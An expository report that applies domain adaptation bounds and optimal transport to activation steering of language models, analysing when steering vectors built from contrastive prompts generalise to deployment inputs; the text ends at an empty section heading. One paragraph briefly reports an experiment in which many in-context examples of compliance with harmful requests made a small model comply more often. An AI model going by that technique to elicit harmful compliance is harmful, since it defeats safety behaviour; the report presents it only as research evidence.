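# What domain adaptation theory implies about whether activation steering generalizes to novel inputs

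## How steering vectors are made and how deployment inputs differ from the training prompts

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without retraining it. While the model generates text, a developer adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to its internal state. This can make the model refuse more requests, for example, or flatter the user less. The vector usually comes from a few hundred short prompts that the developer wrote or collected beforehand, but users can type anything, so the vector may not work on their inputs. Domain adaptation, a branch of machine learning theory, studies whether something learned on one distribution of inputs carries over to another, mostly for classifiers.

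### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, takes the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The paper calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything the earlier layers have added. The final total sets the probabilities for the next token.

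Here, an activation is the content of the residual stream at one token and one layer. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta used in much steering research, has 32 layers, and each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each layer changes the activation slightly by adding a vector to it, and steering adds one more. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, which helps explain how steering at a single middle layer can change the output.

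### Building the vector

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early method that needs only two prompts. It subtracts the model's activation on a text with the opposite of the wanted property (hate, for instance) from its activation on a text with that property (love). With a single pair, the result also reflects many incidental differences between the two texts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues instead averaged over hundreds of pairs, and most of the later tests examine their method.

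Each of their pairs contains the same two-option question twice, ending once in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the other letter. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that uses the same method, gives an example for short-sightedness in which the model can have 100 dollars after a week (A) or 10 dollars right now (B). The text ending in B shows the behaviour. Since everything before the last letter is identical, subtraction cancels the topic and the phrasing, but not the letter itself. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore randomised which letter stood for the behaviour.

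The developer runs the model on both texts, records the activation at the answer letter in one chosen layer, and averages the differences over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are the two answers, and a(·) is the recorded activation. The result is the difference in means, which is the mean activation on texts that show the behaviour minus the mean on texts that do not. At inference the developer replaces each activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the steering strength and a negative α reverses its direction. Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour and added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of the 7B model.

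The method has barely changed since. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) computes its steering vector v from half of a set of 100 items and adds αv at layer 40, at every token. It also rescales v to length one, so an α of 2 changes the activations by a different amount than it would in a paper that does not rescale v.

Two dimensions are enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose three pairs give these (invented) activations:

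| Pair | Without the behaviour | With the behaviour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (4, 2) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (2, 3) | (3, 2) |
| Mean | (0, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |

The steering vector is v = (3, 1). Suppose also that the later layers produce the behaviour whenever the first number in the activation is above 1.5. A new question of the same sort has activation (−0.5, 1.5) and does not produce the behaviour without steering. Steering with α = 1 changes the activation to (2.5, 2.5), which is above the threshold and among the points in the "with" column, so steering works as intended.

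Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, justified using the mean of the differences by proving that, among all fixed vectors, it gives the smallest average squared distance between a shifted "without" activation and its "with" partner. They also note that the best vector depends on the dataset, and that a small average distance does not guarantee a small distance for a given input.

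The dependence on the dataset is easy to make exact. Write d for the difference within a pair. For any vector v, the average of ‖d − v‖² equals the spread of d around its own mean plus ‖mean of d − v‖². On the three pairs above the second term is zero, because v is the mean, and the spread is 2/3. Now imagine that on the inputs people really send, the differences average (1, 3). The second term becomes 2² + 2² = 8. Collecting more pairs of the original kind does nothing about that 8. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, about 150 pairs were enough for most of 36 datasets to give a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from 500 pairs. That is reassuring about sampling noise. It means the vector has settled on the right average for the training prompts, and says nothing about the average anywhere else. (Distance between activations is also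 only a stand-in for behaviour, which depends on what the later layers do with the point.)

### The domain adaptation problem

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the example of a system that learns to diagnose heart disease from adult patients and must then diagnose infants. The developer can measure its error on adults but needs to know its error on infants, for whom there are usually no confirmed diagnoses to check against. The standard guarantees that low error on a sample implies low error on future cases do not apply here, because they assume that both come from the same distribution. Domain adaptation is the study of when and how the error on one population still provides information about the error on another, given that the inputs and outputs are of the same kind and only their probabilities have changed.

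Panickssery and colleagues tested each steering vector on 50 held-out questions in the same format as the training pairs. On Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector (corrigibility is willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, so a vector can fail even on questions in its training format. Both results come from multiple-choice questions of one style. The researchers also tested free-form answers, but someone deploying a chatbot wants to know how well the vector works on that chatbot's own traffic.

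Domain adaptation uses data from the deployment distribution, typically unlabelled inputs. For example, an algorithm can use unlabelled images from a new hospital scanner to learn how they differ from the old ones. The standard recipe for a steering vector uses no deployment inputs, so it faces a harder problem that researchers call domain generalization. The scope of that term varies. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025), for example, reserves it for downstream tasks with classes that never appeared in pretraining. Kouw and Loog remark that generalizing to wider populations is "perhaps too ambitious", which is why the field focused on specific target populations instead. A developer with logs of real prompts could avoid the harder problem, because those logs contain the unlabelled data that adaptation methods need.

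The terms "source" and "target" also vary in meaning between papers. In domain adaptation, "source" means the training distribution and "target" the deployment distribution. Tan and colleagues use the words in nearly that sense, for the prompt setting where they extract a vector and the one where they apply it. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) treats steering as a map from one distribution of activations to another, and calls toxic activations the source and non-toxic ones the target. Both can come from the training prompts. In this report, "training" and "deployment" refer to inputs, and steering moves activations from the unwanted side, μ, to the wanted side, ν.

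The closest published link between domain adaptation theory and activation steering is probably a position paper, *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026). It argues that steering is a form of model adaptation and cites the domain adaptation theorists Ben-David and colleagues when it defines generalization. It offers criteria for comparing methods but no theorem about steering vectors. Nobody seems to have published a domain adaptation bound for steering vectors. The bounds used below are proved results, but their application to steering vectors is this report's own.

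### Three ways the inputs can change

Let x be an input and y the response the developer wants from the steered model. Their joint probability is the product of p(x), how often the input occurs, and p(y | x), how likely y is to be the wanted response to that input. Kouw and Loog classify distribution shifts by which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) alone. In steering, the usual cause is a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's text). The new prompt changes the input but not the label, so taking ten dollars now is still the short-sighted choice. Tan and colleagues inserted instructions into the system prompt or the user's message, then applied vectors extracted under one set of instructions to questions asked under another. The vectors often still worked, but for several behaviours they did not.

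The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by p_deployment(x)/p_training(x), so that examples typical of deployment count for more. One could weight contrastive pairs the same way before averaging, but this requires deployment prompts, and even a fairly small difference between the distributions can make it unreliable. In an example from Kouw and Loog, both distributions are normal with mean zero, and the training distribution has variance 1. Once the deployment variance exceeds 2, the weights have infinite variance, and in practice a single example can determine the result.

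Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). For example, a developer building a refusal vector for a public chatbot might label refusal as the right response to a question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller, while a hospital's reference tool should give the number. If the prompts are identical, inspecting them won't reveal the difference, and Kouw and Loog state that adaptation is impossible in this case without labelled deployment data. Steering can face a similar problem even when the prompts differ. If the system prompt mentions the hospital but the activation at the steered layer barely reflects it, two requests with different right answers will have almost the same activation.

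Contrastive activation addition adds the same vector to the model's activations whatever the input. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) considers this a major limitation because the method ignores how strongly the context already elicits the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues' sample outputs include a mild example. They built their refusal vector from questions a model should not answer directly, such as how to get a plagiarised essay past a detector, and then asked the steered model for its favourite planet. It replied that an AI assistant has no personal preferences when the vector was added, and picked Earth when the vector was subtracted.

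The worst of the three is missing support. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives nonzero probability, and deployment may include inputs outside the training distribution's support. Suppose every contrastive pair is in English and a user writes in Swahili. The weighting remedy fails because the weight would have zero in its denominator and there is no Swahili pair to weight. The vector may still work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* lists "universality" among the properties a direction might have, and illustrates it with word vectors, where *man* minus *woman* points in roughly the same direction as the German *Mann* minus *Frau*. But universality depends on how the model represents language, and English pairs provide no evidence of whether it holds.

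Rodríguez and colleagues estimate their maps from hundreds of samples and expect the largest errors where samples are scarce. When they want to suppress a behaviour, they therefore change a coordinate of the activation only if its value lies within the range observed in samples of the unwanted behaviour.

### The shift that steering itself causes

Steering introduces a shift that an ordinary classifier does not face, in addition to input shift, the difference between training inputs and deployment inputs. The later layers learned to process activations that arise naturally from text, but steering gives them h + αv instead. This steering-induced shift is present even when the deployment inputs match the training prompts perfectly.

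*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a version of this for difference-in-means vectors built from at least two prompts on each side. With probability one over the model's random initial weights, the steered activation on one prompt differs from the natural activation on any other prompt, and the paper extends this result to trained models. The intuition is that there are only countably many prompts, so the natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted point has no chance of landing exactly on another. Because the theorem rules out only exact equality, it would hold even for a steering vector too small to change a single word of the output. The paper leaves the question of whether steered activations come close to natural ones to future work.

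So how far steering moves an activation from natural ones matters more than whether it moves it away at all, and the evidence on distance is mixed. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers lowered the quality of free-form text, so they restricted their range of α. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this effect by assuming that stronger steering moves activations further from the region natural ones occupy, and that the rest of the network decodes them less reliably there. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), steering in a straight line produced outputs far from the model's natural ones, while steering along paths that followed the natural activations kept outputs close to natural. By contrast, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers pull a disturbed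 activation back towards natural ones, and that steering works by pushing the activation into a different basin of attraction. If so, modest departures do little harm, but a push large enough to move one activation into a different basin may be too small to move another that starts elsewhere.

That last possibility combines the two shifts, as the invented example shows. Suppose an unfamiliar prompt produces the activation (−4, 2). With α = 1 it moves to (−1, 3), where the first number is still well short of the 1.5 needed, so steering fails through input shift alone. Doubling α moves the unfamiliar prompt to (2, 4), which is over the line, but its second number is now higher than in any of the six training activations. Doubling α also moves the ordinary question at (−0.5, 1.5), which α = 1 handled well, to (5.5, 3.5), beyond the training activations in both coordinates. A test on held-out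 questions only checks where steering moves the activations of the questions it includes.

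## Steering as a map between two distributions of activations

Optimal transport studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement, and several recent papers use it to describe steering. *DiMaS* (2026), a paper on steering models that control robots, defines steering as learning a map from the distribution of activations without a feature to the distribution of activations with it. One popular map adds the difference between the two distributions' means to each activation.

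A developer uses training prompts to fit a map from μ, the distribution of unwanted activations, to ν, the distribution of wanted ones. In deployment, the corresponding distributions are μ′ and ν′, which differ from μ and ν. Transport theory gives a way to calculate how far the original map's output on μ′ will be from ν′.

### Why a difference in means is a transport map

Write T#μ for the distribution of T(a) when a is an activation drawn from μ. A function T is a transport map from μ to ν if T#μ = ν. Many functions usually qualify, and the optimal one moves activations the least, as measured by the average squared distance between a and T(a). The square root of that smallest average is the Wasserstein distance, W(μ, ν). (The full definition considers every way of pairing activations from one side with activations from the other, so it gives a number even where no map exists.)

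For any pairing of activations X from μ with activations Y from ν, the average of ‖Y − X‖² is at least the squared distance between the two means, and it equals that minimum exactly when Y − X is the same for every pair. Adding a constant vector meets this condition. So if adding the difference in means turns μ into ν, no other map from μ to ν moves activations by a smaller average squared distance.

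Two Gaussian (normal) distributions with the same covariance matrix, which records how far the activations spread in each direction, differ only in their means. Adding the difference in means is therefore the optimal transport map between them. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* from the general formula for W² between Gaussians, which is the squared distance between the means plus a term for the difference between the covariances that is zero when they are equal. They conclude that difference-in-means steering implicitly assumes equal covariances.

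Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved a related result in *Representation Surgery* without assuming Gaussian distributions. They considered all affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a constant, and required only that the steered activations have the same mean as the wanted ones. The map that meets this requirement with the smallest average squared change is again the translation by the difference in means, which leaves the spread of the activations unchanged.

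### Unequal spreads, and earlier methods as special cases

The spreads do differ in practice. Rodríguez and colleagues compared activations on toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and found different standard deviations on the two sides. For a single coordinate of the activation, let ma and σa be the mean and standard deviation on the unwanted side, and mb and σb those on the wanted side. The optimal map between two Gaussians is then

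T(a) = (σb/σa)a + (mb − (σb/σa)ma)

This maps an activation one standard deviation above ma to one standard deviation above mb. When σa = σb, the formula reduces to a + mb − ma, which again adds the difference in means.

With many coordinates, the ratio σb/σa becomes a matrix computed from the two covariance matrices. Singh and colleagues proved that the resulting map is the smallest affine change that matches both the means and the covariances. The matrix is hard to estimate because an activation of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million separate variances and covariances, which a few hundred samples cannot determine. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore treat each coordinate separately. They sort its values from each distribution, match them by rank, and fit a straight line to the matched pairs. They call the framework Activation Transport (AcT) and this version Linear-AcT.

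Their paper also shows that many earlier methods have the same form. Each replaces a coordinate a with ωa + β, but they choose ω and β differently. These methods include AURA and Det-zero, which change only selected coordinates.

| Method | Slope ω | Constant β |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | 1 | difference between the activations on one pair of prompts |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1 | mb − ma |
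| Inference-time intervention | 1 | a direction taken from a classifier that separates the two sides |
| AURA | below 1, and lower for coordinates that detect toxicity better | 0 |
| Det-zero | 0 | mb |
| Linear-AcT | fitted to the sorted samples | mb − ωma |

AcT also gives the steering strength a natural scale. It replaces an activation a with (1 − α)a + αT(a), so α = 0 leaves the activation unchanged and α = 1 applies the whole map. When T is a translation by v, this is the same as adding αv, and the steered mean should match the wanted mean at α = 1.

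### When one constant vector is the right map

The strictest condition comes from an idealised case in Im and Li, where adding the same vector v* to any activation without the behaviour gives its paired activation with the behaviour. Averaging the differences between pairs then recovers v* exactly, while a classifier may find roughly the right direction but the wrong length. If pairs in deployment also differ by v*, the vector is right for each of them, however unfamiliar the prompt.

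Even then, the activation has to start on the unwanted side. The maps that Singh and colleagues analyse change only activations on that side. Contrastive activation addition also shifts activations already on the wanted side, moving their mean from mb to mb + v.

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, give a condition under which the vector has the right direction. They assume that the activations from both sides together form an elliptical cloud, and that a flat boundary perpendicular to one of the cloud's principal axes separates the sides. They prove that the difference in means is then perpendicular to the boundary, so a steered activation reaches it by the shortest route. Intuitively, symmetry gives the two sides the same mean along every other axis, so the difference has no component along those axes.

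If the boundary cuts the cloud at an angle, the vector tilts towards the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose the variances along two axes are 9 and 1, and the shortest route to the boundary runs halfway between the axes. The difference in means then points along (9, 1), by a standard property of elliptical distributions. An activation moved in that direction travels about 28% further to reach the boundary than by the shortest route.

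Bodin and colleagues argue for computing the vector from the model's own fine-tuning data, and tested this on Tülu-3-8B, an open model whose fine-tuning data is public. They scored each vector by how many responses it could flip between refusal and compliance at some strength. The best vector came from one of the fine-tuning datasets and scored 0.990. But a vector from an outside dataset, HH-RLHF, scored 0.977, higher than the vectors from the other two fine-tuning datasets. The same three datasets also came top on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which, as far as is known, had not trained on any of them. The choice of dataset matters (the worst scored 0.730 on Tülu), but the advantage may depend little on whether the model trained on it.

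A blog post from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, makes no assumption about the shape of either distribution. Suppose the model reads a concept through an unknown linear score, w·a plus a constant, that predicts the developer's labels better than a constant guess would. The post proves that every such score rises when the activation moves along the difference in means. Along any other direction, at least one such score falls. The difference in means is therefore the safest direction when w is unknown.

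The post does not cover what this implies for input shift. Adding αv changes a linear score by αw·v, whatever the starting activation. If the later layers were linear, the vector would therefore have the same effect on every input. So when a vector has a weaker or opposite effect in deployment, either the later layers respond non-linearly or they use a different w on those inputs.

A last condition concerns how much the ideal shift varies between inputs. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) start from a fine-tuned model and calculate how a small weight update would shift the activation at a given layer. That shift, J(x), depends on the input activation x, so they average it over a sample to get one constant vector. They prove that the average squared gap between J(x) and this vector is at most D²Q²/2, where D is the largest distance between two sample activations and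 Q limits how fast J changes with x.

We can extend the same reasoning to a new activation. If the limit Q still holds between the sample and the new activation, the gap between the new activation's ideal shift and the constant vector is at most Q times that activation's average distance from the sample. The error can therefore grow in proportion to that distance. We cannot confirm from the sample alone that Q still holds for the new activation.

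### What input shift does to the map

Suppose T works well in training, so that T#μ is close to ν. Two standard facts limit how far T#μ′ can be from ν′, and the application to steering is made here. The first is the triangle inequality: going from T#μ′ to ν′ by way of T#μ and ν cannot be shorter than going directly. The second concerns the Lipschitz constant of T, written L, which is the largest factor by which T can stretch the distance between two activations. Applying T to both μ′ and μ can increase the Wasserstein distance between them by at most that factor. Together they give

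W(T#μ′, ν′) ≤ L·W(μ′, μ) + W(T#μ, ν) + W(ν, ν′)

A test on held-out training questions provides information only about the middle term. The first term measures how far the unwanted activations have moved in deployment, and the last measures how far the wanted ones have moved. L is 1 for a steering vector, because adding the same vector to two activations doesn't change the distance between them. For the affine map of one coordinate, L is σb/σa.

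The inequality is often pessimistic. It adds the movement of μ to the movement of ν, even if both moved the same way and the map still fits. For translations there is an exact result. Let δ′ be the difference in means in deployment, wanted minus unwanted. Adding αv changes the mean of μ′ and nothing else about it, so

W(T#μ′, ν′)² = ‖αv − δ′‖² + (a term for the difference in shape)²

The second term is the Wasserstein distance between μ′ and ν′ after subtracting each one's mean, and it doesn't depend on v or α. The error in the mean is the distance between αv and δ′. If a new system prompt shifts μ′ and ν′ by the same vector, δ′ stays the same and the steering vector fits as well as before, however large the shift.

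Without steering, the error in the mean is ‖δ′‖. Expanding ‖δ′ − αv‖² shows that steering with a positive α reduces this error only if v·δ′ > α‖v‖²/2. A vector at right angles to δ′ therefore increases the error, as does a vector that points in the right direction but is too long. The error is smallest when α = v·δ′/‖v‖², which is negative when the angle between v and δ′ is more than 90°.

A developer could estimate δ′ by writing contrastive answers to logged deployment prompts. The answers are needed because the prompts alone show where activations have moved, but not the direction from there to the wanted activations.

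Some errors in the training data cancel in the same way. Bodin and colleagues consider a dataset in which only a share π of the examples comes from the right distribution, and the mean of the rest is off by ε. The mean of the whole dataset is then off by (1 − π)ε. The steering vector is the difference between two such means, so an error that is the same in both cancels.

### A one-dimensional example

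Let μ = N(0, 2²) and ν = N(4, 1²), normal distributions with means 0 and 4 and standard deviations 2 and 1. The translation adds 4 and produces N(4, 2²), which has the right mean but twice the standard deviation of ν. Its Wasserstein distance from ν is 1. About 95% of activations from ν lie between 2 and 6, but nearly a third of the translated ones fall outside that range. The affine map T(a) = a/2 + 4 produces ν exactly. It is clearly better on the training data, and Rodríguez and colleagues prefer it partly because a constant shift can push activations out of their natural range.

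Suppose both means increase by 10 in deployment, so that μ′ = N(10, 2²) and ν′ = N(14, 1²). The translation correctly sends the mean from 10 to 14. The affine map sends it to 10/2 + 4 = 9, which misses by 5, even though it fitted the training data better.

The general inequality holds for both maps but ranks them in the wrong order. It allows an error of up to ½·10 + 0 + 10 = 15 for the affine map and 10 + 1 + 10 = 21 for the translation, while the true distances are 5 and 1, respectively.

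More generally, if both distributions shift by s, a map with slope ω that matched the means in training misses the new wanted mean by |1 − ω| times |s|. Only a slope of 1 avoids this error. Det-zero has slope 0, so it puts every activation at the old wanted mean and would miss by the full 10.

Constant vectors have their own weakness when the difference between the sides changes. The unwanted mean in deployment is 10 throughout the table.

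| Wanted mean in deployment | Difference δ′ | Error without steering | Error of the translation | Error of the affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

In the second row, the vector points the right way but overshoots, leaving the steered mean three times as far from the wanted one as it would be without steering. A strength of 0.25 would have been right. In the third row, the vector points the wrong way, so any positive strength moves the mean farther from the wanted one, and the distance grows with the strength.

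The affine map's errors are smaller in those two rows only by luck. The map halves every activation's distance from 8, and the deployment activations happen to start just above 8. If the unwanted mean had been −10 and the wanted mean −12, the affine map would have raised the mean to −1 and missed by 11, while the translation would have missed by 6.

An affine map's output depends on the starting activation, which makes the map risky on unfamiliar inputs. In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) use the full-covariance version to update facts in a model, such as the name of the US president. They apply the map only to inputs close to the centre of the distribution it was fitted on, because they expect unpredictable results elsewhere.

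### Why steered activations match no prompt's natural activations

In these examples, steered activations can coincide with natural ones, but the theorem of Mishra and colleagues rules this out for a real model. Their proof fixes two different prompts and treats the gap between the steered activation on one and the natural activation on the other as a function of the model's weights. If the model is built from suitably smooth functions, the squared gap is real-analytic, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point. This remains true with the steering vector included, because the vector is itself an average of activations.

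A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so if the gap is positive for one setting of the weights, random weights make it zero with probability zero. The paper constructs such a setting for each case. Because prompts are countable, the result covers every pair at once. For trained models, the paper relies on an earlier proof that different prompts still give different activations after a finite number of gradient steps.

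They also consider a vector chosen to force a match at one token. Even then, the activations almost surely differ at the next token.

The proof for difference-in-means vectors assumes that the contrastive prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in all the prompts on one side. Chat prompts break the second assumption as stated, since they usually all begin with the same template, but a weaker assumption seems to be enough for the construction. The theorem also ignores rounding, which limits a real model to finitely many activations. The authors found similar experimental results in a model with weights rounded to 4 bits.

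This report derives the theorem's consequences for domain adaptation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Consider the event that some prompt produces a given activation. It has probability 1 for natural activations and 0 for steered ones, so the total variation between them is 1, the maximum, for any nonzero α. The density ratio used for reweighting also fails, because the natural distribution lacks support where the steered activations lie. A guarantee that depends on either quantity is therefore uninformative when applied to exact activations.

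The Wasserstein distance does not have this problem, because it takes account of how far apart the activations are. Suppose natural activations were whole numbers and steering added 0.001 to each. The two sets would not overlap at all, yet the Wasserstein distance would be only 0.001. In general, steering at one layer moves the distribution of activations there by a Wasserstein distance of exactly |α|·‖v‖. (HΔH-divergence, the measure in the best-known domain adaptation bounds, can also stay small, because it counts only differences that a chosen class of rules can detect.)

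### What distances between activations leave out

The developer cares about behaviour, which depends on what the later layers do with the activation. If a behaviour score changes by at most K per unit of distance between activations, then the average score after steering differs from the average over the wanted activations by at most K·W(T#μ′, ν′). But for deep networks, the provable values of K tend to be far too large to be useful.

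In the one-dimensional example, the Wasserstein distance is the same whether the overshoot from 11 to 14 is harmless or ruins the output. The overshoot would be harmless if the later layers produced the behaviour for any activation above 10.5, but it would ruin the output if they produced gibberish above 13.

Rodríguez and colleagues showed experimentally that a better transport map does not necessarily steer much better. On Gemma2-2B, their translation cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.54%, and their affine map cut it to 0.56%. On Llama3-8B, the share fell from 5.80% to 1.38% with the translation and to 1.35% with the affine map. The affine map was slightly better at making answers truthful.

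In experiments steering Gemma2-2B to write about a chosen concept, the affine map worked best around α = 1, as the theory predicts. The translation worked best around α = 2.5, well above the strength meant to match the means. Abdullaev and colleagues give different clusters of activations different shifts. They found no improvement from also allowing the clusters different spreads, possibly because they had too few samples.

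Matching two distributions perfectly can also introduce unwanted changes. If the non-toxic training texts are also more formal, a perfect transport map would shift activations towards formality too. *MidSteer* (2026) describes distribution matching as suited to tasks where the statistics of the two classes fully characterise the desired change. Its own method is designed to minimise changes to everything except the chosen concept.

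Mishra and colleagues' experiments most clearly separate the distance between activations from the behaviour they produce. They steered three small models (about a billion parameters or fewer) and searched token by token for a prompt that would reproduce the steered activations. The same search recovered the original prompt from natural activations, but on steered ones it failed at the first token every time. When they instead took the nearest available token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, so the closest natural activations they could find produced the model's unsteered behaviour.

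They also found activations that produced the new behaviour but were further from the steered ones. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they placed up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before a new harmful request. With more examples, the model complied more often, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered activations.

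## What the generalization bounds say about a steering vector

Distances between activations still don't determine the share of deployment prompts on which the steered model behaves wrongly, which is the number a developer cares about most. The best-known domain adaptation bounds deal with error rates directly. They apply to any rule that gives yes-or-no answers, and a steered model becomes such a rule once someone defines what counts as showing the behaviour.

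### Two bounds on the deployment error

*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2007) bounds a classifier's error on a new distribution by the sum of its error on the old distribution, a measure of how different the two distributions look, the total error of the best single rule for both, and terms for sampling error. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) refines that result and presents a simpler bound before it.

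Write e_train(h) and e_deploy(h) for the shares of training and deployment inputs on which a rule h gives the wrong answer. The simpler bound is

e_deploy(h) ≤ e_train(h) + d₁ + c

Here d₁ is the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance and so lies between 0 and 2. The last term, c, is the share of inputs whose right answer differs between training and deployment, measured under whichever of the two distributions makes it smaller. Under pure covariate shift, c is zero.

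This bound gives almost no information about steering. Every training prompt in contrastive activation addition contains two lettered options, and almost no chatbot user's message does, so the L1 distance d₁ is close to 2 and the bound allows an error rate above 100%. The bound would be this loose even if the format had no effect on the model. Ben-David and colleagues also object that nobody can estimate the L1 distance between arbitrary distributions from a finite sample.

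Their main bound counts only the differences that matter to some hypothesis class, the set of rules from which the learner chooses. For any two rules in the class, compare how often they disagree on training inputs with how often they disagree on deployment inputs. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair of rules produces, so it also lies between 0 and 2. The bound is

e_deploy(h) ≤ e_train(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ*

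where the joint error λ* is the lowest value of e_train + e_deploy that any single rule in the class achieves.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ*. If h is wrong on a deployment input, then either h* is wrong there too or the two rules disagree, so e_deploy(h) is at most e_deploy(h*) plus the rate of disagreement in deployment. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds the rate of disagreement in training by at most ½ d_HΔH. And two rules can disagree on a training input only if one of them is wrong, so the rate in training is at most e_train(h) + e_train(h*). Adding everything up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* making up λ*. (The 2007 version measured divergence with single rules. The proof needs pairs, hence the change.)

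### The terms for a steered model

Both bounds are theorems about classifiers, and neither paper discusses language models. To apply them, we fix the model, the layer and a judge that decides whether a response shows the behaviour. Each steering vector v defines a rule that takes a prompt and outputs "yes" if the steered model's response shows the behaviour. The hypothesis class contains the rules for all possible vectors, where v has already been multiplied by the strength α. An error is a prompt on which the behaviour appears when it shouldn't, or fails to appear when it should.

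The theorem assumes that a rule always gives the same answer to the same input, but models often sample their words at random. One way to handle this is to treat the random draws as part of the input, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) does in a related proof. The bound holds for every rule in the class, so it applies regardless of how the developer found v.

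The joint error asks whether any one vector works on both kinds of prompt. It limits the deployment error from below as well as from above. Since no vector has a total error below λ*, every vector satisfies

e_deploy(v) ≥ λ* − e_train(v)

If λ* is 40% and a vector fails on only 2% of the training prompts, it must fail on at least 38% of the deployment prompts. Collecting more training pairs or computing the vector differently cannot change this.

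Suppose first that the developer wants the behaviour on every prompt, such as a formal tone in every answer. An ordinary classifier could always answer "yes" and never be wrong, so λ* would be zero. But a steering vector has to make the model write formally, and perhaps no single vector can do that on both kinds of prompt. Since the right answer is the same everywhere, whether the problem has a solution depends on λ*.

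The invented model from the first section shows the behaviour when the first number in its activation is above 1.5. Suppose it also writes gibberish when that number is above 6, and the judge counts gibberish as an error. The number is spread evenly between −1 and 1 across the training prompts and starts at −4 on every deployment prompt. Adding 3 works on every training prompt and fails on every deployment prompt. The deployment prompts need a shift of more than 5.5, which pushes at least a quarter of the training prompts above 6, so λ* is 0.25. If the model never wrote gibberish, a shift of 6 would work on every prompt and λ* would be zero. A shift of 3 would still fail on every deployment prompt, but the developer could fix that by raising α.

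The divergence in this example is 2, because shifts of 0 and 3 disagree on every training prompt and on no deployment prompt. The bound therefore allows any deployment error, with or without the gibberish. This is the right result here, since the vector fails on every deployment prompt.

When the developer wants the behaviour on every input, any response without it is an error, so the developer can measure the error rate directly by running the steered model on logged deployment prompts and counting the errors.

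Refusal is different because the right behaviour depends on the prompt. A count of refusals doesn't tell the developer how many were correct, and a vector that makes the model refuse everything is wrong on every harmless request. The class contains the zero vector, so λ* cannot exceed the sum of the unsteered model's error rates on training and deployment prompts. If those rates are 3% and 4%, λ* is at most 7%. But a low λ* doesn't rule out failure on every harmful prompt. If only 1% of deployment prompts are harmful, a model that never refuses has an error rate of 1%. A developer should therefore apply the bound to harmful and harmless prompts separately.

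Concept shift can also raise λ*. In the hospital example, the reference tool should answer questions about lethal doses, but in training the right response is to refuse them. Suppose these questions make up 5% of the training prompts and 30% of the hospital's traffic. If the activations don't reflect the setting, any vector gets these questions wrong in either training or deployment, so λ* is at least 5%. A vector that is perfect in training gets all of them wrong in deployment, which is 30% of the traffic. The remaining 25 points enter the bound through the divergence, because these questions are more common in deployment.

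Nobody can estimate λ* without correct answers for the deployment prompts, and *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists bounds of this type as containing a term that cannot be estimated. In ordinary learning, if a class contains no good rule, a large training sample will reveal this because every rule in the class will do badly on it. In domain adaptation, some rules may do perfectly on the training data even though all of those rules fail in the new domain. Ben-David and colleagues (2007) concede this but expect such cases not to arise in realistic problems if the class is rich enough. This is less reassuring for steering, because a single constant vector gives about as limited a class as one could choose.

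### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

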